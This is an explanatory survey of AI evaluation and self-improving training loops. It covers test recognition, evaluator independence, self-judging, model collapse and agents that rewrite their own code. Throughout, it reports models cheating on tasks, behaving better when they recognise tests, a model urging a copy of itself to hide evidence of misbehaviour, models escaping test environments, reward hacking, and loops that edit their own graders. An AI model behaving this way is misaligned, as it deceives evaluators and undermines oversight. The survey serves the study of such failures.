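The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the middle estimate is extremely uncertain. Counting those attempts as failures may understate what the model can do, since it might also have been able to complete the tasks properly. METR considers none of the three estimates reliable. It relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research. Forecasts that extrapolate from time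 horizons need similar judgement about which numbers to trust.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell when someone is testing it may behave differently in normal use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. The same year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of its automated audit transcripts. It could have recognised tests more often than that, since a model may recognise a test without saying so.

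Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of normal conversations, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would see it misbehave in only 1% of tests. More tests of the same kind would make that estimate more precise, but wouldn't bring it closer to the real rate of 10%.

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned substantially about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that these problems were so easy to see. If a later model showed far fewer, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. A clean result can therefore mean either that the model is safer or that the test is weaker, and METR says that telling which requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

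Testing can also be dangerous. In 2026, some test environments failed to contain the models inside them, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

### Independence and accountability

People would still have a role in testing even if machines became better at every test. A company that tests its own model has a stake in the result, whether its staff or its software does the testing. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the section on AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the report's use of a staff survey, partly because of the small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions.

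Outside evaluators still depend on AI companies for access. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

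Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model comes too late. Some of the most serious risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, therefore wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees.

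Anthropic began giving a METR team access of this kind in October, as its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms. Six METR employees have desks at the company and can use most of its internal tools, but they can't see customer data or, in general, the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove information in narrow categories that it set in advance. METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect.

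Even when outside testers have had access, the public has not always been able to see the evidence. On 5 November METR published a report on how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, and its reputation matters as much as its technical skill.

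Financial ties can also weaken evaluators' independence. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly to act as another embedded evaluator, and Tom's Guide notes that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms give them less than the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Both companies also signed a White House accord that commits them to external auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary, and the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can examine.

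The decision to release a model raises the question of who is accountable most directly. Tests can help estimate how often the model will fail, but they can't determine how many failures are acceptable, or whether the people who bear the risk are the ones who benefit. A company could let an AI system make the release decision, but a user harmed by the model would still need a person or organisation to hold responsible.

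## Models that train on their own output

Developers can use a model's test scores to retrain it as well as to decide whether to release it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people supply the problems and often the reference answers. A model that trains on its own output takes over part of this work by setting its own problems, grading its own answers or writing its own training material.

If a model solves a problem in two of ten attempts, training makes the text of the two successful attempts more probable and the rest less so, and the model might then succeed three times in ten. If all ten attempts get the same score, there is no basis for favoring any of them. The method therefore needs problems near the limit of the model's ability and a score that separates good answers from bad ones. Ren and colleagues group these methods by whether the training signal comes from examples the model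 writes, judgements it makes, or the results of acting in an environment.

### Self-play with an outside checker

A Python interpreter is one such environment. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used one to train models without giving them any human-written problems. A single model both sets the tasks and solves them:

1. The model sees a few earlier tasks and writes a new program with an input for it. For example, the program might reverse a list and drop the first item, with the input [4, 7, 9].
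2. Python runs the program twice. If it crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs, the system discards it. Otherwise the output, here [7, 4], becomes the reference answer.
3. The model attempts the task with one part missing. It may have to predict the output, find an input that produces the output, or write a program from examples of inputs and outputs.
4. Python checks each attempt. When the task is to write a program, the check includes examples that the model hasn't seen.
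5. The training program rewards the model for correct solutions. It also rewards the model for setting a task that it sometimes fails. A task it solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, the share it failed, but one it always or never solves earns nothing.
6. The training program updates the weights using both rewards, and the cycle repeats.

The answers are reliable because the model doesn't have to supply them when it writes the task. The reward for setting tasks is cruder because it measures difficulty rather than usefulness. The model would get a reward of about 0.5 for a program that scrambled its input beyond recognition and returned "yes" or "no", since guesses would be right half the time, but it would learn little from the task.

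Self-play raised the average benchmark score of a coding model with 7 billion weights from 40.2 to 50.4. Its coding average rose by 5 points and its mathematics average by 15.2, although it had practised only on code. Its overall score was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion weights to 13.2 with 14 billion. A Llama model, however, gained less from self-play (3.2 points) than from training on human-selected mathematics problems (4.5 points).

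"Zero data" also applies only to this last stage of training. Each model had already learned from enormous amounts of human text and code, and could not otherwise have written a working program to start the loop.

### When the model is its own judge

Most useful work can't be checked by running code. In 2024 Weizhe Yuan and colleagues tried self-rewarding language models, which grade their own answers. Over three versions, a Llama 2 model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. Its answers also became more than twice as long, and the AlpacaEval judge tended to give higher scores to long answers, so the true gain was probably smaller.

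Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested a similar loop on school mathematics, where hidden reference answers could show whether the model was really improving. This is the experiment that Chen and colleagues cite as a warning about self-judging. Each round worked as follows:

1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions.
2. The same model judged whether each answer was correct, without a reference answer.
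3. The system paired an answer the judge had accepted with one it had rejected for the same question.
4. The training program made the accepted answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers to a separate set of questions, up from 72%. But only about 20% matched the hidden reference answers, the same as before training. If the model's own verdicts had been the only measure, it would have seemed to have nearly mastered the subject.

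Training made the model's wrong answers more convincing to the judge. When Zhou kept the original judge unchanged, it accepted 89% of the wrong answers the model wrote after training, compared with 65% of those it wrote before. The judge becoming more lenient therefore can't fully explain the problem, and freezing the judge would not have solved it.

Using several judges did not solve the problem either. A panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of wrong answers, even though every judge had to accept an answer for it to pass. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted about 47%. The judges' tendency to make the same mistakes worsened the result, but the main cause was that each judge accepted so many wrong answers. Training a model directly against such a panel raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%.

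The result also depends on how often the model is wrong. If the model's accuracy is *a*, and its judge accepts a share *r* of right answers and *w* of wrong ones, the judge's pass rate is *ar* + (1 − *a*)*w*. The pass rate can't exceed the accuracy by more than 1 − *a*, because only that share of the answers is wrong. At 20% accuracy, the gap was 74 percentage points out of a possible 80. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap was only 9 points.

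To keep the model's accuracy low, Zhou prevented it from reasoning in the main experiment. The results are therefore more relevant to problems that a model usually gets wrong, where improvement would matter most, and don't estimate how badly self-judging works in ordinary use.

### The gap between generating and verifying

A model can learn from its own judgement only if it recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them. Earlier examples showed why checking an answer can be easier than producing one, but this does not guarantee that a model will check well. The judge in Zhou's experiment could solve 93% of the problems itself, yet it accepted most wrong answers because seeing an answer influenced its judgement.

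Asking the judge to solve the problem before comparing answers made a large difference. The table applies the measured acceptance rates to 1,000 answers, of which 200 are correct.

| How the model judges | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the answer, before training | 193 | 521 | 27% |
| Reads the answer, after training | 193 | 725 | 21% |
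| Solves the problem without seeing the answer, then compares | 194 | 8 | 96% |

In the first two rows, training on the accepted answers would be little better than training on all of them. The last row gives a much cleaner training set from the same model, with no outside help. But this works only when the judge can solve the problem and the answers are easy to compare. In a separate coding experiment, the smallest judge became less reliable when it had to solve the problem first, because most of its solutions were wrong.

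When Zhou replaced the judge with the true reference answers, accuracy rose by only about three percentage points. Accuracy stayed almost flat when the model solved each problem before judging. The unreliable judge is therefore only part of the reason the model made no real progress, though it does explain why the model appeared to improve.

A model can also gain only so much this way. The judge was far better than the answer writer partly because only the judge could reason. Once a model answers as well as it checks, it can learn little more from its own judgement. To keep improving, it must also become a better judge or get evidence from somewhere else.

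### SEAL and self-written training material

SEAL, which Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT introduced in 2025, lets a model write the material it will train on. In one experiment, the model had to learn the facts in a passage well enough to answer questions without rereading it:

1. The model reads the passage and writes several sets of notes, such as lists of what the passage implies.
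2. The system trains a separate copy of the model on each set.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage from memory.
4. The training program makes the original model more likely to write notes like those that led to the best scores.

Before training, a model with seven billion weights answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this to only 33.5%, and adding the model's first attempts at notes raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of learning to write better notes, the model scored 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it scored with notes from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

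SEAL comes closer to recursive self-improvement than a loop that only practises problems, because the model learns to produce better updates to itself. But people supplied the questions that determined which notes were better. Learning new passages one after another also made the model forget earlier ones. Evaluating a single set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds, because the system had to train a copy of the model on them and then test it. That is practical for a small model and a short passage, but would take much more computation for a large model learning a whole subject.

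### Worsening labels and model collapse

A model can train without a checker or a reference answer by answering the same question several times and treating the most common answer as correct. Researchers call this answer a pseudo-label. R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues described in 2025, used this method with two copies of one model. One copy wrote mathematics problems that were difficult for the other, and the second copy trained on its own most common answers.

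As the problems became harder each round, the accuracy of the pseudo-labels fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. Majority voting amplifies whatever the model already tends to do. On a yes-or-no question, the majority of nine independent attempts is right 73% of the time if each attempt is right 60% of the time, but only 27% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. A loop that selects difficult problems therefore moves towards the ones it labels incorrectly.

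R-Zero still raised the average mathematics score of a model with four billion weights from about 43 to 49 over those three rounds. Imperfect labels can be useful while most are correct, but the share of correct labels was falling, so it is doubtful that the gains would continue for many more rounds.

Starting with some human answers can make pseudo-labels improve over time instead of getting worse. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes a method that starts with some easy problems that people have answered, then adds pseudo-labels on which the model's attempts agree. The pseudo-labels became more accurate over three rounds, even as the problems became harder. With labels for only 10% of the data, the method outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning with labels for all of it.

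Model collapse is a different problem, and can occur even when nobody is trying to raise a score. In a paper first released in 2023, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text from the one before, and found that rare material disappeared and the output deteriorated. If 1% of texts mention a subject, a random sample of 100 texts has a 37% chance of leaving it out. A model trained only on a sample that left it out would have no information about the subject, and neither would later models trained only on that model's output.

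Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in April 2024 that this result depends on throwing the original data away. They tested both replacing the data each round and adding new data to everything collected so far. In a simple statistical model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so it is 100 times as large after 100 rounds as after one. If the data accumulate, each round adds less error than the last. The total grows as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, so it never exceeds about 1.64 times the error after one round. Keeping the real data also prevented collapse in their experiments with language models.

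Training on generated data probably doesn't have to ruin a model, because developers can keep their human text and usually filter what their models write. But preventing collapse only stops the model from getting worse. To improve, it needs new information about which outputs are good, such as the results of running code.

### Training by AI agents

An AI system can also run the whole training project, choosing the data and settings as well as generating examples. Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, gave this job to coding agents at Amazon. Their system trained a Nemotron model with 30 billion weights for a public competition on logical puzzles. In each of four rounds:

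1. Eight agents each received a copy of a working training program that people had built and checked.
2. One agent ran it unchanged to measure random variation. The other seven tried different changes to the data or training settings, and fixed their own failed runs.
3. Another agent collected the results, including scores from the competition's public leaderboard.
4. A managing agent used the results to rewrite the search instructions for the next round, under fixed rules that it could not edit.

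The leaderboard score rose from 0.80 to 0.82, 0.84, 0.85 and then 0.86. The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries as of 1 June 2026. Shi and colleagues report that no human intervened between building the starting program and submitting the final model, but most of the final score came from the human-built baseline.

In the third round, the system's internal score jumped from 0.84 to 0.93, but its leaderboard score barely changed. The managing agent then told the others to look for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score. In the fourth round, the internal score fell to 0.89 and the leaderboard score reached its highest point.

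Shi and colleagues call this a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. It did avoid a form of overfitting that often misleads people. But people had already decided which score to believe, and had set fixed rules for the managing agent to trust the leaderboard and watch for differences between the two scores. Within those rules, the agent worked out what to try next.

The paper calls the leaderboard score "held-out", but the system read it after every round and used it to guide the search, so it is not an independent test. The result comes from one run on one benchmark. Separate coding agents, whose own weights stayed the same, trained the Nemotron model, so it did not train itself.

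Results are weaker on a broader set of skills. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports how well general coding agents trained a basic Qwen model with four billion weights for seven tests, including mathematics, programming and health questions. Before this training, the model averaged 4.5%. An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol raised this to 36.5%, and one using Claude Opus 4.8 reached 30.8%, while the version from Qwen's developers scored 44.8%. The better agent achieved about 79% of the developers' gain. Its model beat their version on one test, which measured the use of software tools, but did much worse on open-ended conversation.

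### Multi-agent self-supervision

In October 2026, Lee, Xu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley and the Japanese company Sakana AI tried a loop in which one model does the work, judges it and suggests improvements. The loop, described in *Recursive Self-Improvement Through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, used Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, and each cycle had two parts.

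The model first looked for better ways to divide a research task among copies of itself. It wrote instructions covering each copy's job, what each should return and the order in which they should work. After the copies finished, the model compared their result with the best so far, kept the better one and revised the instructions.

It then ran each task 18 times with the best instructions and ranked the results. The training program used records of up to 15 of the best runs for each task, but removed the instructions on dividing the work, so the model had to learn to do this unprompted. The model delegated work to a copy of itself in 1 of 110 runs before training and in 87 after two cycles.

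On three tasks kept out of training, two outside models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, preferred the retrained model's work to the original's in 53.9% of judgements after one cycle and 69.9% after two, excluding ties. The first figure is close to the 50% expected if the models were equal. The second suggests a real gain, but on only three tasks.

Chen and colleagues point out that GPT-5.5 had also written the tasks, and that the model did not improve on two benchmarks scored by running code. On one of these, Terminal-Bench 2.0, its score fell from 37.3% to 35.2%, which is within the normal variation between runs. Better organisation may help most with open-ended research, which would explain the lack of improvement on these benchmarks. But the outside judges may also prefer the style of work that this training encourages.

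The paper has some evidence that the improver got better. After one cycle, the original model did better with the newer model's instructions for dividing work than with its own in 64% of comparisons. This resembles a swap test because the same model carried out both sets of instructions. The test is incomplete, though, because the newer model had also done the trial work and judging while developing its instructions, and it had trained on most of the 12 tasks.

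### What people supplied

None of these loops started from nothing. The table lists the main things people provided, apart from the learning method and the computers.

| Method | Starting model | Tasks | Source of the score | When it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen and Llama models | Three task types and one trivial program | Python and rules for valid tasks | After a set number of training steps |
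| Zhou's self-judging loop | Mainly Qwen models | School mathematics questions | Instructions for the model to judge itself | Usually after two rounds |
| SEAL | A Qwen model for the passages | Passages and questions | Reference answers | After two rounds |
| R-Zero | Qwen models, among others | Instructions to write mathematics problems | A rule to accept the majority answer | After three rounds |
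| A-Evolve-Training | A Nemotron model and separate coding agents | Competition puzzles | Internal tests and a public leaderboard | After four rounds |
| Multi-agent self-supervision | A Qwen model | Research tasks written by GPT-5.5 | Instructions for the model to compare its own results | After two cycles |

Further rounds of training can bring smaller gains or make results worse. Chen and colleagues describe ECG-RSI, a system for reading heart recordings, whose gains on outside tests shrank from 13.07 points in the first round to 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third. Another system, DataFoundry, performed best after two rounds, and a third lowered its finance score from 66.1 to 58.3. In a benchmark where agents searched for better training data, 78% of the searches that continued after reaching their best score ended with a lower one.

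A training loop can save every version of a model and return to the best one, but identifying it requires a reliable score. Zhou's self-judging model would have selected a version no more accurate than the original.

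## Programs that rewrite their own code

A coding agent is a language model with a harness, the code that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. Changing the model's weights requires more training, but the harness is itself a set of files, so the agent can edit it in minutes like any other code and then run with the changes.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Current systems use weaker evidence. Some rely on a benchmark score, others rely on a score hidden from the agent or on another model's evaluation, and one checks only that the new code runs properly.

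### Benchmark scores

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps an archive of coding agents and tests each new one on programming tasks:

1. The system picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores.
2. A language model reads the agent's code and the records of its earlier attempts, then rewrites part of the code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 tasks, which is enough to reveal a rewrite that broke something.
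4. If it does well enough, it attempts a set of 50, and its score affects how often the system builds on it.

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) reports results on Polyglot, a benchmark of 225 tasks in six programming languages. Over 80 versions, the agent's score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying model stayed the same, so the gain came from the harness. The paper puts the cost of running this kind of search on SWE-bench at more than $22,000, because each new agent has to attempt so many tasks.

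Fifty tasks is still a small sample. An agent that solves 30% of such tasks in the long run will score below 24% or above 36% about a third of the time, so the best score in a large archive is probably partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues cite a check for this effect in another system, Athanor. When its developers retested 23 of its best candidates, 19 had scored higher in their first test than they did on average afterwards.

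Selecting agents by their benchmark scores can also produce an agent that does well only on that benchmark. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a later system of the same type, raised its accuracy from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 Polyglot tasks that guided its search, but gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two sets of held-out tasks. In the same study, an agent from the Huxley-Gödel Machine lost 3.4 points on one of those sets. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to build on by how well that agent's descendants have done, because an agent's own score can be a poor predictor of how well its descendants will do.

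### Hidden scores

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by hiding the deciding scores from the agent. Their system, AIDE², improves a research agent, a program that repeatedly edits code to raise a measured score, such as the accuracy of a forecast. All five authors work at Weco AI, which develops the agent.

AIDE² has an inner loop, in which the research agent works on tasks, and an outer loop, in which another agent rewrites the research agent:

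1. The research agent receives a task's code and a budget in dollars.
2. It edits the code, runs it and sees a public score. It repeats this until the budget runs out.
3. It hands in one version, which the system scores on data the agent has never seen.
4. The system averages these hidden scores over all the tasks to give the research agent a grade.
5. The outer agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, and rewrites the best version.
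6. The new version goes through the same tasks with the same budgets, and replaces the best version if its grade is higher.

The grade of an agent *a* is its average hidden score, g(a) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T, where *T* is the number of tasks and each *r* is the hidden score on one of them. In an invented example, an agent with hidden scores of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.70 has a grade of 0.70. A rewrite with scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.55 has a grade of 0.75, so the system accepts it even though it is worse at the third task. Because the budgets are equal, a rewrite can't get a higher grade by spending more money.

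In the main run, AIDE² produced 99 rewrites in eight days and accepted seven of them. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Hiding the scores mattered because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the best agent on the public score. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

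Some of these acceptances may be luck. Chen and colleagues calculated how many rewrites a loop would accept if none of them helped. The second score has a 1 in 2 chance of being the highest so far, the third has a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. For 99 rewrites, 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 gives an average of about 4.2 acceptances, so counts of seven, two and four are unremarkable. The size of the gain is somewhat better evidence that the rewrites helped, because luck alone would typically produce a rise of 0.075 only if repeated grades of the same agent had a standard deviation of about 0.03. The calculation assumes that errors in the grades are independent, which is unlikely when every agent faces the same tasks, so Chen and colleagues offer it only as a reference point.

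Accepted changes can also produce no useful result. Chen and colleagues describe a robot-control loop that accepted a change only after testing it in replays, in new scenes and on a held-out task. In 123 rounds the robot never completed its target task. The test for reaching an object used a spherical boundary around the object, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on that boundary.

### AIDE² on other tasks

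AIDE²'s outer loop used the hidden scores to decide which rewrites to keep, so Srikanth and colleagues ran an audit on four benchmarks that the run had not used. In each row below, higher is better, and the figure after ± is one standard error.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench: programming-contest problems | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
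| MLE-Bench: machine learning competitions | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench: machine learning research code | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2: a weather-forecasting model | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent did better than the starting agent on all four benchmarks, but its advantage over the human-built agent is less consistent. The two are level on FML-Bench, and the gap on MLE-Bench is about the size of the uncertainty. The final agent clearly beat the human-built agent on ALE-Bench, but there the human-built agent did no better than the starting agent, a stripped-down version of an earlier Weco product. The WeatherBench 2 test used only one task, with three runs per agent. The result is still interesting because the selection tasks included nothing like weather forecasting, and the final agent found nearly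 the same improvement in all three runs.

Many of the accepted changes are familiar engineering. The starting agent put its entire history into each prompt, so its prompts kept growing. The final agent used a short summary instead, and on two of the benchmarks its prompts were about 50 times shorter by the end of a run. When the budget is in dollars, shorter prompts allow more attempts. The starting agent also kept refining its highest-scoring solution, whereas the final agent divided its attempts among five styles of solution. Every five steps, it tried a different style on the best solution so far.

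Other changes were less useful. One rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, but it never changed the agent's choice. Srikanth and colleagues say the final agent is hard to interpret and may contain more leftover code that has no effect.

Another change fixed a real fault in a scoring script, which abandoned a whole task whenever one test case failed. The fix was sensible, but some of the rise in the grade could have come from better scoring instead of a better agent, and a system that can repair its scoring script might also be able to weaken it.

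A better harness sometimes raised scores more than a better model did. On ALE-Bench, with $20 per run, the small model Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 in the final harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 in the starting one. On MLE-Bench, however, the new harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's score.

Srikanth and colleagues also tested for reward hacking, using a kind of task not used in the run. The agents had to speed up kernels, small programs that do calculations on a graphics chip, and saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train neural networks. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel had seemed faster by itself but then crashed or lost more than half of its speed-up.

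The rate fell from 55% (21 of 38 cases) for the starting agent to 32% (12 of 38) for the final one, compared with 39% (15 of 38) for the human-built agent. The drop from the starting agent is encouraging, but the final agent's three-case lead over the human-built one could easily be chance. This definition also counts honest mistakes, since a kernel can be slow in a real program without having exploited the test. In one accepted rewrite, the model is told that hidden data will decide its score and that it should prefer robust solutions, which may explain part of the improvement.

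No person chose or approved individual rewrites during the eight days. But people had already fixed:

- the models, with Claude Opus 4.7 writing the rewrites and Gemini 3 Flash running the research agent
- the tasks, which covered machine learning, contest-style optimisation problems and agent harnesses
- the budget for each task
- the rule that the highest grade wins
- the agent that wrote the rewrites.

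Weco's human-built agent wrote all 99 rewrites, and the improved agents never took over from it. This choice matters most for recursion, because the run produced a better research agent while the agent writing the changes stayed the same.

### A model's opinion of the code

Testing takes up most of the cost of these systems. Fu and colleagues reduced it by asking a model which versions looked promising. Their system, SIFT, works like the Darwin Gödel Machine but doesn't wait for test results before trying further changes:

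1. A model rewrites an agent, and the new version attempts four tasks to show that it isn't broken.
2. A model judge reads its complete code alongside that of another strong version and picks the better one. It does this for up to ten pairs.
3. The system combines all the judge's verdicts into one strength for each version.
4. It chooses which version to rewrite next from the judge's ranking and any benchmark scores, with a penalty for versions it has already used often.
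5. Meanwhile, the most promising new versions attempt 50 benchmark tasks.

Step 3 uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from their wins and losses. The model assumes that version *i* beats version *j* with probability θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ), where θ is a version's strength. A version with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. The system estimates the strengths that best fit all the verdicts, so it can rank two versions that the judge has never compared directly.

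Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, while testing a version on 50 tasks cost $6. From the same starting point, SIFT reached 35.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 30.7%. Three repeats of SIFT scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. Without a judge, SIFT reached 29.8%. Fu and colleagues give the cost of the best run as $150 in their text and $87 in a table, both far below $22,000. With a different coding model, SIFT scored 31.1% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 30.5%, a difference of one or two tasks.

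On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, the judge was a better guide than the search scores. The version with the highest search score had solved 19 of 50 tasks, but over three runs of the full benchmark it averaged 25 of 89, slightly fewer than the starting agent's 26. The version the judge preferred had solved only 18 of the 50 but averaged 32.7 of the 89. The judge had found that the top-scoring version's main addition, a component for checking its own answers, was switched off by default. This kind of fault is visible in the code but not in a test score. The comparison is based on one search with the judge and one without.

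A model judge worked much better here than in Zhou's experiment with self-graded mathematics, probably in part because its role was limited. It decided only where to search, and benchmark tests still had to confirm the gains. In the best runs, the judge was also a stronger model than the one whose harness it assessed. Fu and colleagues say this makes SIFT "not a pure form of self-judged improvement".

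A loop that can edit its own tests is harder to trust. In some of SIFT's runs, a model proposed giving the agent longer time limits or more retries, so Fu and colleagues restricted which files it could change. Chen and colleagues found 14 studies in which the system changed its own evaluator, and eight of them reported no fixed standard for checking those changes. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which did have such a standard, evolved a proof-writing program and a grader together. The program seemed to beat a human-built rival when that grader was on the panel, but the two were about equal without it, at 4.03 and 4.08.

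### No task scores

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, left benchmark tasks out of the loop altogether. In each round of their method, ELITE:

1. A model reads the agent's code and proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a specific weakness.
2. It implements each proposal in a separate copy of the agent.
3. Fixed checks discard any copy that doesn't run, lacks a necessary part or changes files it shouldn't.
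4. The model compares the remaining copies, looking for changes that work together, overlap or conflict.
5. It writes one new agent that combines the compatible changes.
6. If the new agent passes a stricter set of checks, it replaces the old one.

In one round, for example, one copy could read a command's complete output, another could detect whether the command had succeeded, and the new agent could do both.

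Ren and colleagues ran ELITE and two earlier systems from the same starting agent with the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The scores are averages over three runs.

| | Starting agent | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks | 60.0% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified sample | 64.0% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| Polyglot sample | 64.0% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 69.3% |
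| Task attempts during the search | – | 810 | 800 | 0 |
| Time | – | 43 hours | 16 hours | 5 hours |
| Cost | – | $45 | $30 | $8 |

The two earlier systems used the same 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their search, so their scores in the top row aren't held out. On the other two benchmarks they gained almost nothing, while ELITE improved on both. With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE's lead on those two benchmarks was smaller, and it fell further behind on SWE-bench Pro. The costs here are much lower than $22,000 partly because the search used a cheap model and few tasks.

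ELITE worked without scores, but it still needed fixed checks. Like the shop's sorting checker, these stay the same while the rest of the program changes. When Ren and colleagues removed them, the final agents scored 59.4%, 51.3% and 45.3% on the three benchmarks, below the starting agent on every one.

ELITE also can't detect when it has made the agent worse. Ren and colleagues tested each version from one run after the run had finished. The first accepted change raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 60.0% to 81.7%. The next four added only five percentage points in total, and the score fell twice along the way. Most of the gain came from correcting weaknesses in the starting agent, and improvement did not accelerate in later rounds.

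### Testing the improver

Each of these systems produced a better agent, but the argument for an intelligence explosion depends on systems also getting better at making improvements. Chen and colleagues examined how often studies test for this. They searched a preprint server for papers that used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, and found 114 studies that had built and tested a self-improvement loop. Of these, 90 described their own system as recursive self-improvement. Chen and colleagues distinguish five claims that such a study might make, each requiring different evidence.

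| Claim | Evidence it needs | Studies that report it |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better than the first | Scores on tasks that played no part in selection | 54 of 90 |
| Gains build up over the rounds | Independent tests of successive versions | 27 of the 45 that make the claim |
| The loop works repeatedly | At least two complete reruns, with independent tests of the results | 20 of 90 (22%) |
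| The improver gets better | A swap test | 4 of the 26 that make the claim |
| The improver's gains get larger | Repeated swap tests | Not counted |

A loop can satisfy the first three claims even if the part that makes the improvements never changes. The fourth claim describes recursive self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense, and the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described needs something like the fifth.

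Scores from an ordinary run can't establish the fourth claim, because the improver and the program it works on change together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a loop's first improver raises a program's score from 40 to 50. Four rounds later, a new improver raises the score from 70 to 76. The gain has shrunk from 10 points to 6, so the improver seems to have become worse. A swap test gives both improvers the same programs and the same budget:

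| Starting program | Score after the round-1 improver | Score after the round-5 improver |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, scoring 40 | 50 | 58 |
| Round 5, scoring 70 | 72 | 76 |

The later improver does better from both starting points, by 8 points on the round-1 program and 4 on the round-5 program. Its gain looked small only because the round-5 program was harder to improve. An ordinary run would have produced only two of these four results, 50 and 76. Evidence that the improver's gains were also growing would require a round-9 improver to beat the round-5 one by more than 8 points on the round-1 program, for example by reaching 70 instead of 58.

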